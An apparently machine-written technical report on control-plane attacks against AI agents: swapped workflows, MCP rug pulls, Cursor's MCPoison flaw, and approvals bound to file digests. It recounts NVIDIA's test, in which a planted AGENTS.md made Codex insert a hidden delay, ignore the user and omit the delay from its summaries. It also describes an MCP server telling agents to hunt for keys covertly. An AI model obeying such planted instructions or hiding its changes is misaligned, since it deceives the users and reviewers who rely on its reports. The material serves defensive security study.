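# Control-plane attacks on AI agent deployments: swapped workflows, malicious administrators and compromised updates

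## What controls a deployed AI agent, and who can change it

A control-plane attack changes an AI agent's instructions, tools, permissions, software or records to serve the attacker's purposes. The attacker does not have to deceive the model, because the agent keeps following its configuration after the change.

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes an agent as running in a loop. It receives a goal, reasons over the text it has, picks a tool and the arguments to pass to it, observes the result, and repeats until it decides that it has met the goal. A tool may be a web browser, a database query, an email account or a payment service. Each result is added to the text the model works from, so it can affect which tool the agent picks next.

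Everything the agent handles in that loop (customer messages, order records, search results) belongs to its data plane. The control plane is the settings, permissions and channels that determine what the agent is and what it may do.

### The parts of a refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop runs an agent that answers refund requests. Its workflow, the stored sequence of steps, conditions and tool calls, is at version 12. The agent reads the request, looks up the order, checks the return window, pays if the sum is within the limit or otherwise passes the case to staff, and then writes to the customer. Its prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any customer's message, is at version 7. The shop has fixed the model version so that a newer model does not replace it without notice. The tool list has four entries: order lookup, payment, email, and a parcel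 tracker that a delivery company operates. A guardrail, a configurable filter on a model's inputs or outputs, stops outgoing messages that contain card numbers. A spending limit caps each refund at $200. A log records every run. The agent's software gets new versions from an update channel, here a server that the software's maker runs.

| Object | Who can normally change it | What an attacker gains by changing it |
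|---|---|---|
| Workflow, version 12 | Developers with write access; platform administrators | Refunds that skip the order lookup, or an extra step that copies each order elsewhere |
| Prompt, version 7 | Developers and support managers; platform administrators | A standing instruction that applies to every customer, such as treating certain accounts as already approved |
| Model version | Platform administrators; the model's supplier | A weaker or altered model behind a familiar name |
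| Tool list and tools | Developers and administrators for the list; each tool's supplier for the tool itself | A new way out for money or data |
| Guardrail | Security staff; platform administrators | Card numbers in outgoing mail |
| Spending limit | Finance staff; platform administrators | Large refunds that no person looks at |
| Log | Administrators of the log store | Missing or false evidence of everything above |
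| Update channel | The software's maker; anyone who holds its publishing credentials | Code of the attacker's choice on the shop's servers, and on those of the maker's other customers |

The division of rights in the table is a common arrangement, and a small firm may well have one person in every row.

An attacker who can only read the control plane may still find working credentials there. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), an American research non-profit's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, notes that operators often keep an agent's keys and access tokens in its configuration files for convenience, although safer places to store them exist. Anyone who copies the refund agent's files may therefore get a working key to the payment service.

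Write access is far more valuable to an attacker. According to MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, a malicious change lasts longer than any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration. If the shop runs forty copies of the refund agent from one prompt file, one edit changes all forty. An attacker can also raise the spending limit and remove the hand-over to staff at the same time, so that larger refunds go out without anyone seeing them.

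### How a change reaches the agent

Version 12 of the workflow began as a file in a repository, a shared store that keeps past versions of each file and a record of which account changed what. After a developer's change passes review, a set of automated jobs called a release pipeline builds and signs the software. The pipeline then publishes the finished package to a package registry, a catalogue from which other machines download software by name and version. The shop's servers fetch the package from there. Each stage has its own accounts, and a person who controls one stage controls what the later ones receive. The pipeline's own settings therefore need particular care. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, warn that a single compromised change to them can affect the releases that follow.

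A name and version number don't uniquely identify a file, because whoever runs the store can move the label "version 12" from one file to another. MITRE describes how attackers exploit this in public registries. When an owner deletes or renames an account, an attacker can claim the abandoned name, and systems that still use it then download the attacker's files.

A digest avoids this by identifying the bytes themselves. It is a short fingerprint that a standard mathematical function computes from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 digest. A server that accepts only one particular digest will therefore refuse a substitute, but this check doesn't show whether the original file was any good.

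A digital signature connects a digest to a person or a system. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software computes the signature from the digest and the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed those exact bytes, but not that the content is safe or that the signer was the key's rightful owner. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes the usual assumption that adversaries cannot forge signatures for keys they do not hold. This assumption is reasonable, so attackers have good reason to target the keys or the pipelines with permission to use them.

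The parcel tracker is connected to the agent differently, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that agents use to find and call tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard. Each tool has a description in ordinary language, which the model reads to decide when and how to call it. The shop approved the tracker once, but the delivery company runs the server. Podala Narasimha assumes that an adversary who controls such a server can change its descriptions and responses at any time. These changes don't require a new release from the shop.

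MITRE calls this kind of tampering tool poisoning, and it can affect a tool's description, code or output. Poisoned code can do harm even when the model behaves correctly. In MITRE's example, an email tool sends the agent's message but also blind-copies the attacker.

### Four adversaries

The people who might exploit these routes differ mainly in what they hold at the start.

An outsider with a stolen credential has little more than a password, an access key or a session cookie (the token a browser keeps after a login). MITRE notes that a stolen cookie can give access to agents and management dashboards without the victim's username, password or second login factor, and that it may stay valid for a long time. The outsider gets the rights of the account the credential belongs to. A support clerk's session may show only refund cases, while an administrator's may give access to most of the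 items in the table.

A contributor already has write access to a repository. Contributors may be employed developers, contractors, or volunteers on an open-source component that the shop uses. A second person ordinarily has to approve each change, so a malicious contributor looks for changes whose effect the reviewer will not notice. For instance, the change may be in a file that is part of the authority set (every repository file that an approved run reads by configuration) but is not shown on the reviewer's screen. Barnes and colleagues add that reviewers may trust a change too much because an AI agent produced it.

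A supplier controls something the company takes in from outside, such as the model, the parcel tracker or the agent's program. Suppliers already have a channel that the company's machines trust, so they don't need a login. In its catalogue, MITRE calls a deliberate attack of this kind a "rug pull". The supplier publishes a sound component, waits for people to adopt it, then ships a malicious update. The attack exploits buyers' tendency to examine a component most closely when they first consider it. An honest supplier can also be compromised, as with the tampered release of the coding agent Cline, and the company's servers would receive the bad update through the same channel.

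An administrator can edit workflows, grant rights and change limits as part of the job, and in many companies can also manage the log. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes an insider who plants instructions in the system prompt, or who turns off logging or sandboxing (running code in an isolated environment) to exploit the gap later. The survey then deals mostly with insiders' honest mistakes.

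Two recent architectures also do not fully cover a malicious administrator. Tallam lists insiders with elevated authority among the adversaries, but trusts the component that makes every policy decision and treats its compromise as out of scope. Podala Narasimha, writing about Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, trusts the Kubernetes control plane, the policy software and the service that checks identities. Every design has to trust something, and both papers state their assumptions. But a malicious administrator, or an outsider using an administrator's session, starts inside the part of the system that these designs trust.

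### The difference from prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in content that an agent reads. The attacker can type them to the agent (direct injection) or place them in a web page, email or document that the agent later retrieves (indirect injection). This works because language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. For example, a customer might claim in the middle of a complaint that the shop has already approved a refund and that the agent must pay it at once.

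If the attempt succeeds, the shop loses money, but its workflow, limit and log are unchanged. The $200 cap still applies if software outside the model enforces it. The next customer's case starts afresh unless the agent has saved the planted text in memory that carries over between cases. Dehghantanha compares attack routes by where the attacker's foothold persists, which is the session for prompt attacks and the update channel for supply-chain attacks.

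A control-plane attacker raises the cap itself. Making the model harder to fool does not prevent this, because an agent that follows its operator's workflow perfectly will follow a forged one just as well. Likewise, a digest check on the workflow file does not stop a deceitful complaint, because the complaint leaves the file unchanged.

CaMeL, a defence that Tallam discusses, works out an agent's sequence of actions from the trusted request alone, so that retrieved text cannot redirect the program. This is a strong defence against injection, and it reduces performance only modestly. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as email and banking, agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. But CaMeL relies on the request that the system treats as trusted, so it does not protect against someone who can rewrite trusted instructions.

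The boundary between injection and a control-plane attack is harder to draw for tools, because a hostile tool description is also text that the model reads. MITRE separates a poisoned tool from a benign one that passes on malicious data. If a customer types hostile text into a delivery note and the parcel tracker relays it, that is injection, but if somebody has altered the tracker to produce the same text, the control plane has changed. The model may receive identical words in both cases, but the shop needs to remove the tracker only in the second.

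Injection can also be a first step towards the control plane if the agent has permission to write there. MITRE's *AI Agent* describes an attacker who redirects the agent through an injected instruction, then keeps control by modifying its configuration. Suppose the refund agent can save notes in its workspace, the project folder where it runs, and loads its prompt from the same folder. A hostile complaint gets it to add one line to the prompt file. Every later run starts from the altered prompt, even after a clerk closes the complaint. An injected instruction that gets the agent to reveal a key has a similar result, because the sender then holds a stolen credential.

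The obvious remedy is to withhold the permission. Podala Narasimha gives a Kubernetes rule that stops agents from changing workloads in the control plane's areas or in the area where the agents run. Kubernetes enforces the rule at its own interface, so it holds even if an agent bypasses its usual gateway with a stolen token. The paper reports no measured attack-success rates, so the case for the rule rests on its design. In release pipelines, Barnes and colleagues found no documented system that lets an agent change workflow definitions or approval gates without a person's approval. They doubt this will last. An agent allowed only to write patches today may later get permission to edit workflow definitions, and each extension will look reasonable when somebody proposes it.

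### Names for the problem

Control-plane attacks on agents have no settled name. In Tallam's architecture of June 2026, "workflow integrity loss" describes an agent using its own write permissions to make changes that are each allowed but together turn the authorised business process into a different one. The term does not refer to swapping a stored workflow. In May 2026, Barnes and colleagues put control-plane safety at the top of their research agenda for release pipelines. Their definition of the control plane (pipeline configuration, deployment policies and approval gates) applies equally well to human attackers, though they are chiefly concerned with how much authority people give agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announces ten risk categories from OWASP, a software security foundation. None is named for workflow or control-plane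 changes, and the nearest are "Identity & Privilege Abuse" and "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". The closest match overall is "Modify AI Agent Configuration" in MITRE's catalogue. The catalogue's July 2026 release rates this technique "Demonstrated", and rates the rug pull and tool poisoning, which are attacks through suppliers and their tools, "Realized". MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "Demonstrated" as success in a red-team exercise (a staged attack by testers) or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" as use by a threat actor in a real incident.

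## How an approved workflow is swapped, and how approvals can be tied to exact content

Suppose a manager at the shop approves version 12 of the refund workflow on Monday, and the agent runs it from Tuesday. Anyone with write access can change a file in between. Whether the change takes effect depends on what the approval recorded and what the shop's software checks against that record before a run. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the system checks one state of the files and then uses another.

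Weeks can pass between an approval and the run it permits. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) describes deployment jobs that wait for a reviewer and then fetch whatever a branch (a named line of work in a repository) contains at that moment, which may no longer be what the reviewer saw. A coding agent may get permission for a command and run it later in the session, after other files have changed. Users can also grant a standing approval, which covers later runs without a new request.

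### Approval by name

Until July 2025, the code editor Cursor tied a developer's approval of an MCP server to the server's name. Cursor has a built-in AI agent, and a project folder can contain a configuration file listing MCP servers for the agent. Each entry gives a server's name and the command that starts it on the developer's machine. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor asked the developer to approve an entry when it first appeared, then trusted any entry with the same name, whatever command it contained.

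A contributor to a shared project could exploit this with two commits (recorded snapshots of all the files in a repository). The first would add an entry with a harmless command for a colleague to approve. The second would keep the entry's name but replace the command. Cursor would then run the new command on the colleague's machine, without a new approval prompt, when the project synchronised and each time the colleague reopened it. Charikov and colleagues at the security firm Check Point called the flaw MCPoison and used it to gain lasting remote access in a demonstration. Developers' machines often hold cloud credentials and source code, so an attacker could use this access to attack other systems.

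The official record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), lists versions 1.2.4 and below as affected and rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025. Cursor released the fix, version 1.3, on 29 July, and the record became public on 1 August. On 4 August, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added an assessment to the record that lists exploitation as "none". Check Point published its account the next day, so the assessment is weak evidence of what happened later to developers who had not updated.

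Cursor's release notes did not mention the flaw, so Check Point tested the new version. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a prompt that required the developer to approve or reject the new text. This fix ties approval to the entry's content instead of its name. But the content may only be a command that runs a script stored elsewhere in the project, and editing that script doesn't change the entry.

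Other products still approve by name, at least in part. Hossen notes that the standing approvals in two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, match the text of a command and record nothing about the files the command relies on. A file path is also only a name, and security firms have documented approval prompts that show a path inside the workspace while a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, redirects the write there. Some workspace files take effect without separate approval.

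### Tools that change after approval

When another company runs an MCP server, the user's machine may have no file to compare. The refund agent's parcel tracker, for example, sends its tool descriptions over the network whenever the agent's software requests them. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) warned of rug pulls, in which a tool's description changes after approval. It advised client programs, which connect agents to servers, to store a digest of each tool description and check the description against it before use.

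The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification required explicit user consent before any tool call and told client makers to treat tool descriptions as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server. That exception is a problem here because a server the user has just approved looks trusted. According to *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the protocol had no integrity check for tool definitions, and clients did not alert users when a definition changed.

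Attackers have tried this outside the laboratory. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, August 2026) describes an MCP server that offered text formatting and summaries. The server counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, returned new descriptions that instructed the agent to look for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user. Within 74 minutes, a single GitHub account opened 23 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse) to add the server, or a related script, to unrelated public projects. When Fogel reviewed them, maintainers had merged none; 19 were closed and four were still open.

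Fogel names no victim. The security vendor PolicyLayer had also found no confirmed case with named victims by April 2026, though this is weak evidence because it comes from one vendor's search and predates the August campaign. Fogel does mention postmark-mcp, a counterfeit email package that gained users before an update made it secretly copy outgoing mail, but that attacker changed the package's code rather than a tool description. So there is good evidence that people attempt this attack, but no public account of a specific organisation losing data to a changed tool description.

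The Deadbugz server's malicious descriptions were in the program from the start, so the program's digest was the same before and after the third call. A tester who tried two calls and approved what came back would have seen nothing wrong. To catch the switch, a client has to store a fingerprint of the descriptions it received at approval and compare it with the descriptions it receives at every refresh. Fogel recommends this, along with a fresh approval before a changed tool can influence sensitive actions.

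Such a check would sometimes interrupt honest work. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed a description or a destination at some point while every identifier stayed the same. The registry names of 370 servers now pointed to a different host. Kraishan does not claim that any of these moves were malicious and thinks most were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

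Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found much slower change in the same registry, with 11.9% of server records and 3.3% of descriptions changing within 30 days. The two results are compatible because Bharti followed all servers over a fixed period, while Kraishan looked at the full history of servers that had published at least twice. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the change Bharti recorded. Re-auditing only that 5% would, by Bharti's calculation, catch only about a fifth of the already known servers whose descriptions change next, while comparing digests catches them all.

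Neither study could measure how often the tool definitions that a model reads change between versions, because the registry does not store them. Kraishan recovered definitions from servers' source code, but only as they stood at one moment. Bharti's descriptions are blurbs of at most 100 characters. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) provides the closest figure for the definitions. It found that developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its sample by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%. A client that requires approval after every change will therefore prompt users mostly about ordinary maintenance, and they may get into the habit of agreeing. Showing the old and new text side by side would make a request easier to judge, and Kraishan recommends that the registry publish such comparisons.

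Even an unchanged definition guarantees little about a tool's behaviour. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to tools on 16 MCP servers over 77 days. The answers of seven tools drifted, although every recorded server version stayed the same. Approving a version number or a definition therefore doesn't prevent a remote server's output from changing. The drift isn't a sign of an attack, since a tool that reports current data should give new answers.

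### Approval by the digest of one file

Files in a repository are easier to control. If Cursor had stored the configuration file's digest when the developer approved it, the second commit would have changed the digest and triggered a new approval prompt. OpenClaw, a program for running agents, adopted a similar rule in March 2026 after a security advisory about changes made between approval and execution. It now refuses certain commands unless the approval is tied to exactly one script file. In Hossen's terms, the approval record stores that file's digest.

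Storing a digest of the workflow file alone is not enough, because a run usually reads more than one file. Hossen gives the example of a deployment workflow that calls Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from descriptions in text files. The workflow contains little more than an instruction to run Terraform in a certain folder. The files in that folder load another folder, which sets the permissions of the deployed software. A reviewer approves the workflow, and the system stores its digest. Somebody then edits the permissions file. The checker, the program that compares the stored record with the current files, recomputes the workflow's digest, finds it unchanged and lets the deployment go ahead with permissions that nobody approved.

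Hossen calls the file or command shown to the approver the entrypoint, and the files it leads to delegated files. The attacker in this model needs only an ordinary contributor's write access to one delegated file. They do not have to forge an approval, break SHA-256, or tamper with the checker or the stored record. The approver's decision about the entrypoint may also have been sound. OWASP calls the same technique indirect poisoned pipeline execution when it is used against release pipelines. There, an attacker who cannot edit the pipeline's definition edits a file that the definition refers to.

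### Approval of everything the run reads

Hossen's remedy is to bind the approval to the whole authority set. Let R be the state of the repository and t the task, which is a command or workflow with its parameters. The authority set A(R,t) contains every file in R that the run of t is configured to read. It includes the entrypoint and everything reachable from it through local references, such as scripts, Terraform modules, and the data a policy program uses. A particular run may read only some of these files.

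An approval record can bind files in four ways, which Hossen judges by two properties. A binding is sound if it covers every file in the authority set, so no change to what the run reads can go undetected. It is exact if it is sound and covers no other files, so unrelated edits do not end the approval.

| Binding | What the approval record stores | When it is sound | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
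| Single object | One path and that file's digest | The run reads only that file | The run reads only that file |
| Authority set | One digest over a set S of files and folders | S contains all of A(R,t) | S equals A(R,t) |
| Manifest | The digest of a list, which gives files and their digests | The list contains all of A(R,t) | The list matches A(R,t) |
| Commit | The identifier of one snapshot of the repository | Always, if the run uses that snapshot | The run reads every file in the repository |

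To compute the canonical digest for an authority set, a program sorts the file paths and writes one line for each file, containing the path, a separator and the SHA-256 digest of the file's content. It then takes the SHA-256 digest of all the lines together. Suppose the refund agent's set consists of the workflow, the prompt and a settings file with the spending limit. Changing the limit from $200 to $2,000 changes that file's line, and therefore the final digest. Before a run, the checker repeats the calculation on the current files and compares the results. Two programs get the same digest only if they write the lines identically, so the format has to be fixed in advance.

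A list of files is not enough for a tool that loads everything in a folder, because an attacker could add an unlisted file. Hossen therefore allows folder entries, which bind the names and digests of every file inside. Adding a new reference to an existing file is less of a worry, since it means editing a file that the approval already covers.

A smaller gap remains if the agent rereads the files from the same folder after the checker verifies them, because somebody could change one in between. The agent must run the content that the checker verified, for example from a copy made during the check.

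### How often the approved file stays the same

A single-file check would still catch most changes if developers usually edited the entrypoint whenever they edited a delegated file. Hossen tested whether they do, using the histories of public repositories. Searches for particular kinds of delegation returned 141 candidate files, and Hossen built draft authority sets for 30 of them. An audit that followed each reference by hand left 8 sets unchanged, corrected 12 and excluded 10, including 7 that could not be completed. The remaining 20 sets, each from a different repository, contain 2 to 44 files, with a median of 5.

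Hossen then examined up to 500 commits for each repository, 5,251 in total, and found that 542 changed at least one file in the authority set. In 296 of the 542 (54.6%), the entrypoint stayed the same, so a check on its digest would have missed the change. All of these changes were ordinary development. The percentage therefore measures how often a single-file check misses a relevant change and can't be used to estimate how often attacks occur.

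The figure is rough because three repositories supply 203 of the 296 commits, and one of them alone supplies 130. Without that one, the share falls to 43.6%. When Hossen resampled the 20 repositories to allow for this clustering, the 95% interval ran from 35.6% to 70.6%. The type of delegation also made a large difference. The entrypoint stayed the same in 145 of 184 relevant commits for workflows that deploy software from separate templates and settings, compared with 1 of 24 for programs that generate workflow files.

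Hossen also searched for repositories with delegation and chose cases to cover different forms of it, so the study cannot show what share of all workflows has this weakness. The count includes harmless changes, because correcting a typo in a comment changes the digest, just as adding a permission does. Still, relevant changes that left the entrypoint unchanged appeared in 15 of the 20 repositories, which is enough to show that checking a single file would not usually be adequate for workflows like these.

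### Two edits under an unchanged file

Hossen also used local copies of two of the repositories to show what an attacker could do with such a change. In the first, the approved file was a workflow that deploys cloud infrastructure through Terraform. One of the deployed roles (a named set of permissions) could read a storage area. Hossen gave the role write access as well by adding a block to a delegated Terraform file. The single-file check accepted the workflow because that file was unchanged, but a check over the 44 files of the authority set rejected the change.

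In the second repository, the approved file was a policy program that determines how much review a proposed change needs, but its thresholds were in a separate settings file. Hossen changed one line of the settings, lowering the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from 1 to 0. Again the single-file check accepted the result and the authority-set check rejected it. Hossen ran the repository's own code on the edited settings, and the output showed that high-risk changes needed no human approval. This is arguably the worse of the two attacks because it removes a safeguard on later changes.

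Neither demonstration involved a live system, and Hossen did not deploy the altered role. In a third demonstration, on a small purpose-built example, the approved command did run under the single-file check and reported administrator rights among the permissions it deployed. It did not run under the authority-set check.

### Coding agents as authors of approval records

A coding agent seems a natural choice to list the files in the authority set, since it has read the repository and often already writes the description that the user approves. In June 2026, Hossen tested two agents in this role: Codex, running gpt-5.5 with reasoning effort set to none, and Claude Code, running claude-sonnet-4-6. Each agent wrote approval records for four tasks, including a single-file control, with eight runs for every combination of task and record format.

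When the format had room for one file, the agents recorded the entrypoint in all 128 runs. They still did so when Hossen also asked them to describe the other files in prose. Another format let them flag that one file was not enough. They raised this flag in 44 of 48 runs on the tasks with delegated files, but also in 15 of 16 control runs, where one file was enough. The flag is therefore no use for deciding which approvals need a fuller check.

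The most informative format allowed a set of files. After Hossen excluded two runs in which the agent had read an earlier answer, 62 records remained. The agent computed the digest correctly in 61 and wrote the paths in a slightly different form in the other. Fifty-nine records covered all the audited files available to the agent. Only 24 matched the audited set exactly, or 40 counting the whole folder that the tool loads in one task. Most of the others included too many files, which is safe but leads to unnecessary requests.

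The Terraform task gave the least consistent results. Given the same files and prompt, the two agents produced five different sets of files in 16 runs. Codex named the same 43 files every time. Claude Code produced four different sets in eight runs, and two of its records listed five workflow files and none of the 42 Terraform files. Both records' summaries mentioned that the workflow uses Terraform. The digests in these records were correct, so a checker that relied on them would have accepted any change to the Terraform files.

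Four tasks are too few to estimate an error rate, and a newer model, or the same model with more reasoning, might list files more reliably. But an incomplete record would still look exactly like a complete one, and recomputing the digest only confirms that the listed files are unchanged. An attacker who could influence the agent would only need to make it leave out one file.

Hossen concludes that the checker should compute the digest itself and take the set of files from a source it can verify. Some tools can record what they read. For instance, Terraform can save a plan that contains the configuration it used and then carry out that plan. A project can also keep a manifest, a reviewed list of the files each task needs, and the approval can bind the manifest too, so that removing a file from it triggers a new request. The simplest option is to bind whole folders, but this requires some extra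 approvals and can miss files elsewhere. In two of the three tasks with delegated files, one relevant file was outside the main folders. The agent's own list can still serve as a proposal to compare with one of these sources.

A more formal design has the same dependence. In *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, Zhu and Wang (2026) bind permission for an agent skill, a reusable package of instructions and code, to everything the skill depends on. They prove that a changed dependency cannot use the old permission unless the hash function is broken. The proof explicitly excludes changes outside the declared dependencies, and cryptography cannot ensure that the declared list is complete.

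### Pinned commits and standing approvals

The list is unnecessary if the reviewer approves one commit and the system runs exactly that commit. A commit identifies every file in the repository, so nothing the run reads from the repository can change unnoticed. Hossen recommends this wherever a run can be pinned to a commit, and it is hard to see a good reason to do otherwise when a person already approves each deployment. The reviewed job only has to fetch the commit the reviewer saw instead of the latest state of a branch.

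Commit pinning does not suit a permission that should stay valid through unrelated changes. A developer who allows a coding agent to run the deployment command for a month does not want the permission to end when a colleague corrects the documentation. Hossen's commit counts give an idea of how often each choice would require a new approval if a standing approval had to cover all 5,251 commits.

| What the standing approval binds | Commits that end the approval | Relevant changes that pass unnoticed |
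|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | 0 | 542 |
| The entrypoint's digest | 246 | 296 |
| The authority set | 542 | 0 |
| One commit | 5,251 | 0 |

Binding the authority set leads to a new approval request on about one commit in ten. The rate varied from 20 of 1,034 commits for policy programs to 131 of 277 for reusable workflow steps, where the requests might become tiresome. These figures are upper limits, because a system only needs to request approval when somebody next wants to run the task, and several commits may have accumulated by then. The zero in the last column for the authority set assumes that the set is complete.

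No reviewers took part in the study, so it did not measure how many bad changes they would have caught. A digest mismatch shows only that something has changed. The approver still has to notice the line that lowers an approval count to zero, possibly among dozens of harmless edits. This is a reason to show approvers only what has changed since the last approval, and to keep the authority set as small as the task allows.

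### The refund agent's approvals

Suppose the shop's refund workflow reads four other files from its repository: the prompt, the tool list, the guardrail settings and the spending limit. A contributor changes the limit from $200 to $2,000. The change goes through if the shop approved "version 12" by name, or if it stored a digest of only the workflow file, which has not changed. Checking a digest of all five files would stop the next run until somebody approves the new limit.

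For releases of the agent, pinning to a commit is simpler. The shop approves a particular commit as version 13, builds the agent from it, and stores the digest of the finished package with the approval. The servers accept only that digest. Versioned approval should work this way. The developers' standing permission to run the deployment command is better suited to an authority-set binding, because it has to last while they work on the rest of the repository.

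Several things the agent relies on may not be in the repository. The finance team may set the spending limit in the payment service's dashboard, the model runs on its supplier's machines, and the delivery company operates the parcel tracker. Hossen's guarantee covers only repository files, so package registries, the machines that run the jobs, cloud settings and secrets need their own controls. The shop could extend the same idea by comparing the payment service's limit with the approved value before each run, and by comparing the tracker's descriptions with the ones it approved. It still couldn't verify the code behind the tracker, so the tracker's output should never be enough to release a payment.

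The guarantee also holds only if the attacker cannot alter the approval record or the checker. An administrator who controls both could raise the limit and store a matching digest, and the next check would pass. Restricting who can approve changes and who can edit the approval record is therefore as important as choosing what the digest covers.

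## How files in a workspace reconfigure an agent

Developers often keep part of a coding agent's control plane in files in the same folder as the code it works on. The agent's software loads these files when it opens the folder, and usually has no approved version to compare them with. Anyone who can write to the folder may therefore be able to change the agent's instructions, permissions or tools without access to the account of the person running the agent.

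### What an agent loads from a project

An instruction file contains standing guidance in ordinary language, such as coding conventions or how to run the tests. Codex and similar agents read AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, agents treat AGENTS.md as trusted context by design. The file affects a coding agent much as the prompt affects the refund agent.

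Settings files configure the software around the model. In Claude Code, they can choose the model, list commands that run without approval, and set environment variables, which are named values that other programs read when they start. They can also define hooks, which are commands that the agent's software runs at set events, such as the start of a session, regardless of what the model produces. Tool lists name the project's MCP servers. For local servers, they also include the start commands, which made the Cursor flaw CVE-2025-54136 useful to an attacker.

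According to Anthropic, Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits to the running session, including changes to hooks and permissions. An attacker's edit can therefore take effect in the middle of a developer's task.

### Which settings take precedence

Several files can set the same option to different values. Claude Code uses the value from the highest source in this table that sets it.

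| Source, highest first | Who normally writes it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Managed settings | The organisation's administrators | Every machine the organisation deploys them to |
| Command line | The person who starts the session | One session |
| Project local file | The developer, or Claude Code when the developer grants a standing approval | One project on one machine |
| Shared project file | Anyone who can commit to the repository | Every copy of the project |
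| User file | The developer | All of the developer's projects on one machine |

The shared project file outranks the developer's own user file. This lets a team agree on one configuration, but it also lets a contributor's commit override a colleague's general preferences. A colleague who notices the change can override it in the project's local file. Claude Code combines the permission lists from all the files instead of letting one override another, so a project file can add commands that run without approval, but it can't remove a colleague's restrictions.

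Anthropic has limited what a shared project file can do on its own. The file's allow rules and most of its environment variables take effect only after the developer trusts the folder, but its deny rules apply immediately. Since version 2.1.257, the file can no longer turn on the mode that skips permission prompts.

The local file has weaker protection. Claude Code saves standing approvals there, and applies the file's allow rules without a trust decision as long as Git, the version-control program, doesn't track the file. Anthropic reasons that the file belongs to the developer, not the repository. But a malicious program running under the developer's account could also write to it, and reviewers of the repository wouldn't see the change because the file normally stays out of commits.

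Suppose several people at the online shop use a coding agent to maintain the refund workflow. A contractor who can edit the repository, but has no access to the payment service, adds a hook to the shared settings. When a colleague who already trusts the folder downloads the change and starts a session, the hook runs with the colleague's rights. If the colleague's machine holds a payment key, the contractor can use the hook to get it without involving the model.

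### NVIDIA's test of Codex

An attacker doesn't need a contributor's account if the project uses a package that the attacker controls. NVIDIA's red team (staff who attack systems to test them) demonstrated this against Codex in 2025. They set up a small Go program that printed "Hello, World!" and gave it a dependency (an outside library) that they had written. A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI".

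Codex began the task in a new isolated environment with the agent's internet access switched off. The build step ran the library, which checked for an environment variable that Codex sets. The library found the variable and wrote a new AGENTS.md file into the project. On an ordinary machine without that variable, it would have behaved normally.

The new file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the start of any Go program, ignore the user's request, and leave the delay out of every summary and commit message. Codex followed them. The resulting program waits five minutes before doing anything else, and its greeting is unchanged. Codex also inserted a comment to ask AI summarisers not to mention the delay, and the pull request summary omitted the delay.

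NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how much risk the attack added beyond that of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether the change would be visible in the diff, the line-by-line comparison that reviewers see. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond what compromised dependencies and existing inference APIs (services for calling a model over a network) already allow, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment but argues that redirecting the agent adds a new dimension to the risk from compromised dependencies.

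OpenAI's argument is hard to fault for the delay itself. The library was already part of the program, so it could have paused for five minutes on its own. It could also have edited the source files directly, and those edits would have remained after the library was removed, as the agent's did.

The mention of inference APIs presumably means that malware can already call a model to write code suited to its victim. This fits the test less well, because with internet access off, the library should not have been able to reach an outside model. It could, however, use the one already working on the project. The attacker wrote a page of English instead of code for a particular target, and could reuse that page on unfamiliar Go projects. The agent then presented the result with a description of the change the developer had asked for. If the library had edited the files directly, the change would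 have had no explanation, and the agent or a reviewer might have questioned it.

A careful reader of the diff would still have found the delay, because it was one line of a short program. NVIDIA replied to OpenAI that manual review has limits, but it reports no trial with reviewers and no comparison with a library that edits files itself, so the added risk is unmeasured. OpenAI seems right that the attack gives attackers no new way to get in. Its conclusion is less convincing when the agent has credentials, tools or a network connection that the dependency lacks, because the attacker can then use them through the instruction file.

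### Malware that stays in agent settings

Attackers who could already run code on developers' machines have since also written to agent settings, which suggests that they expected to gain something from it. On 29 April 2026, a worm (malware that spreads copies of itself) appeared on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, in four packages that developers use to build business applications for SAP's systems. Likhith (2026) reported the worm in *A Mini Shai-Hulud Has Appeared* for the security firm StepSecurity, whose tools had detected it within minutes of the first malicious release.

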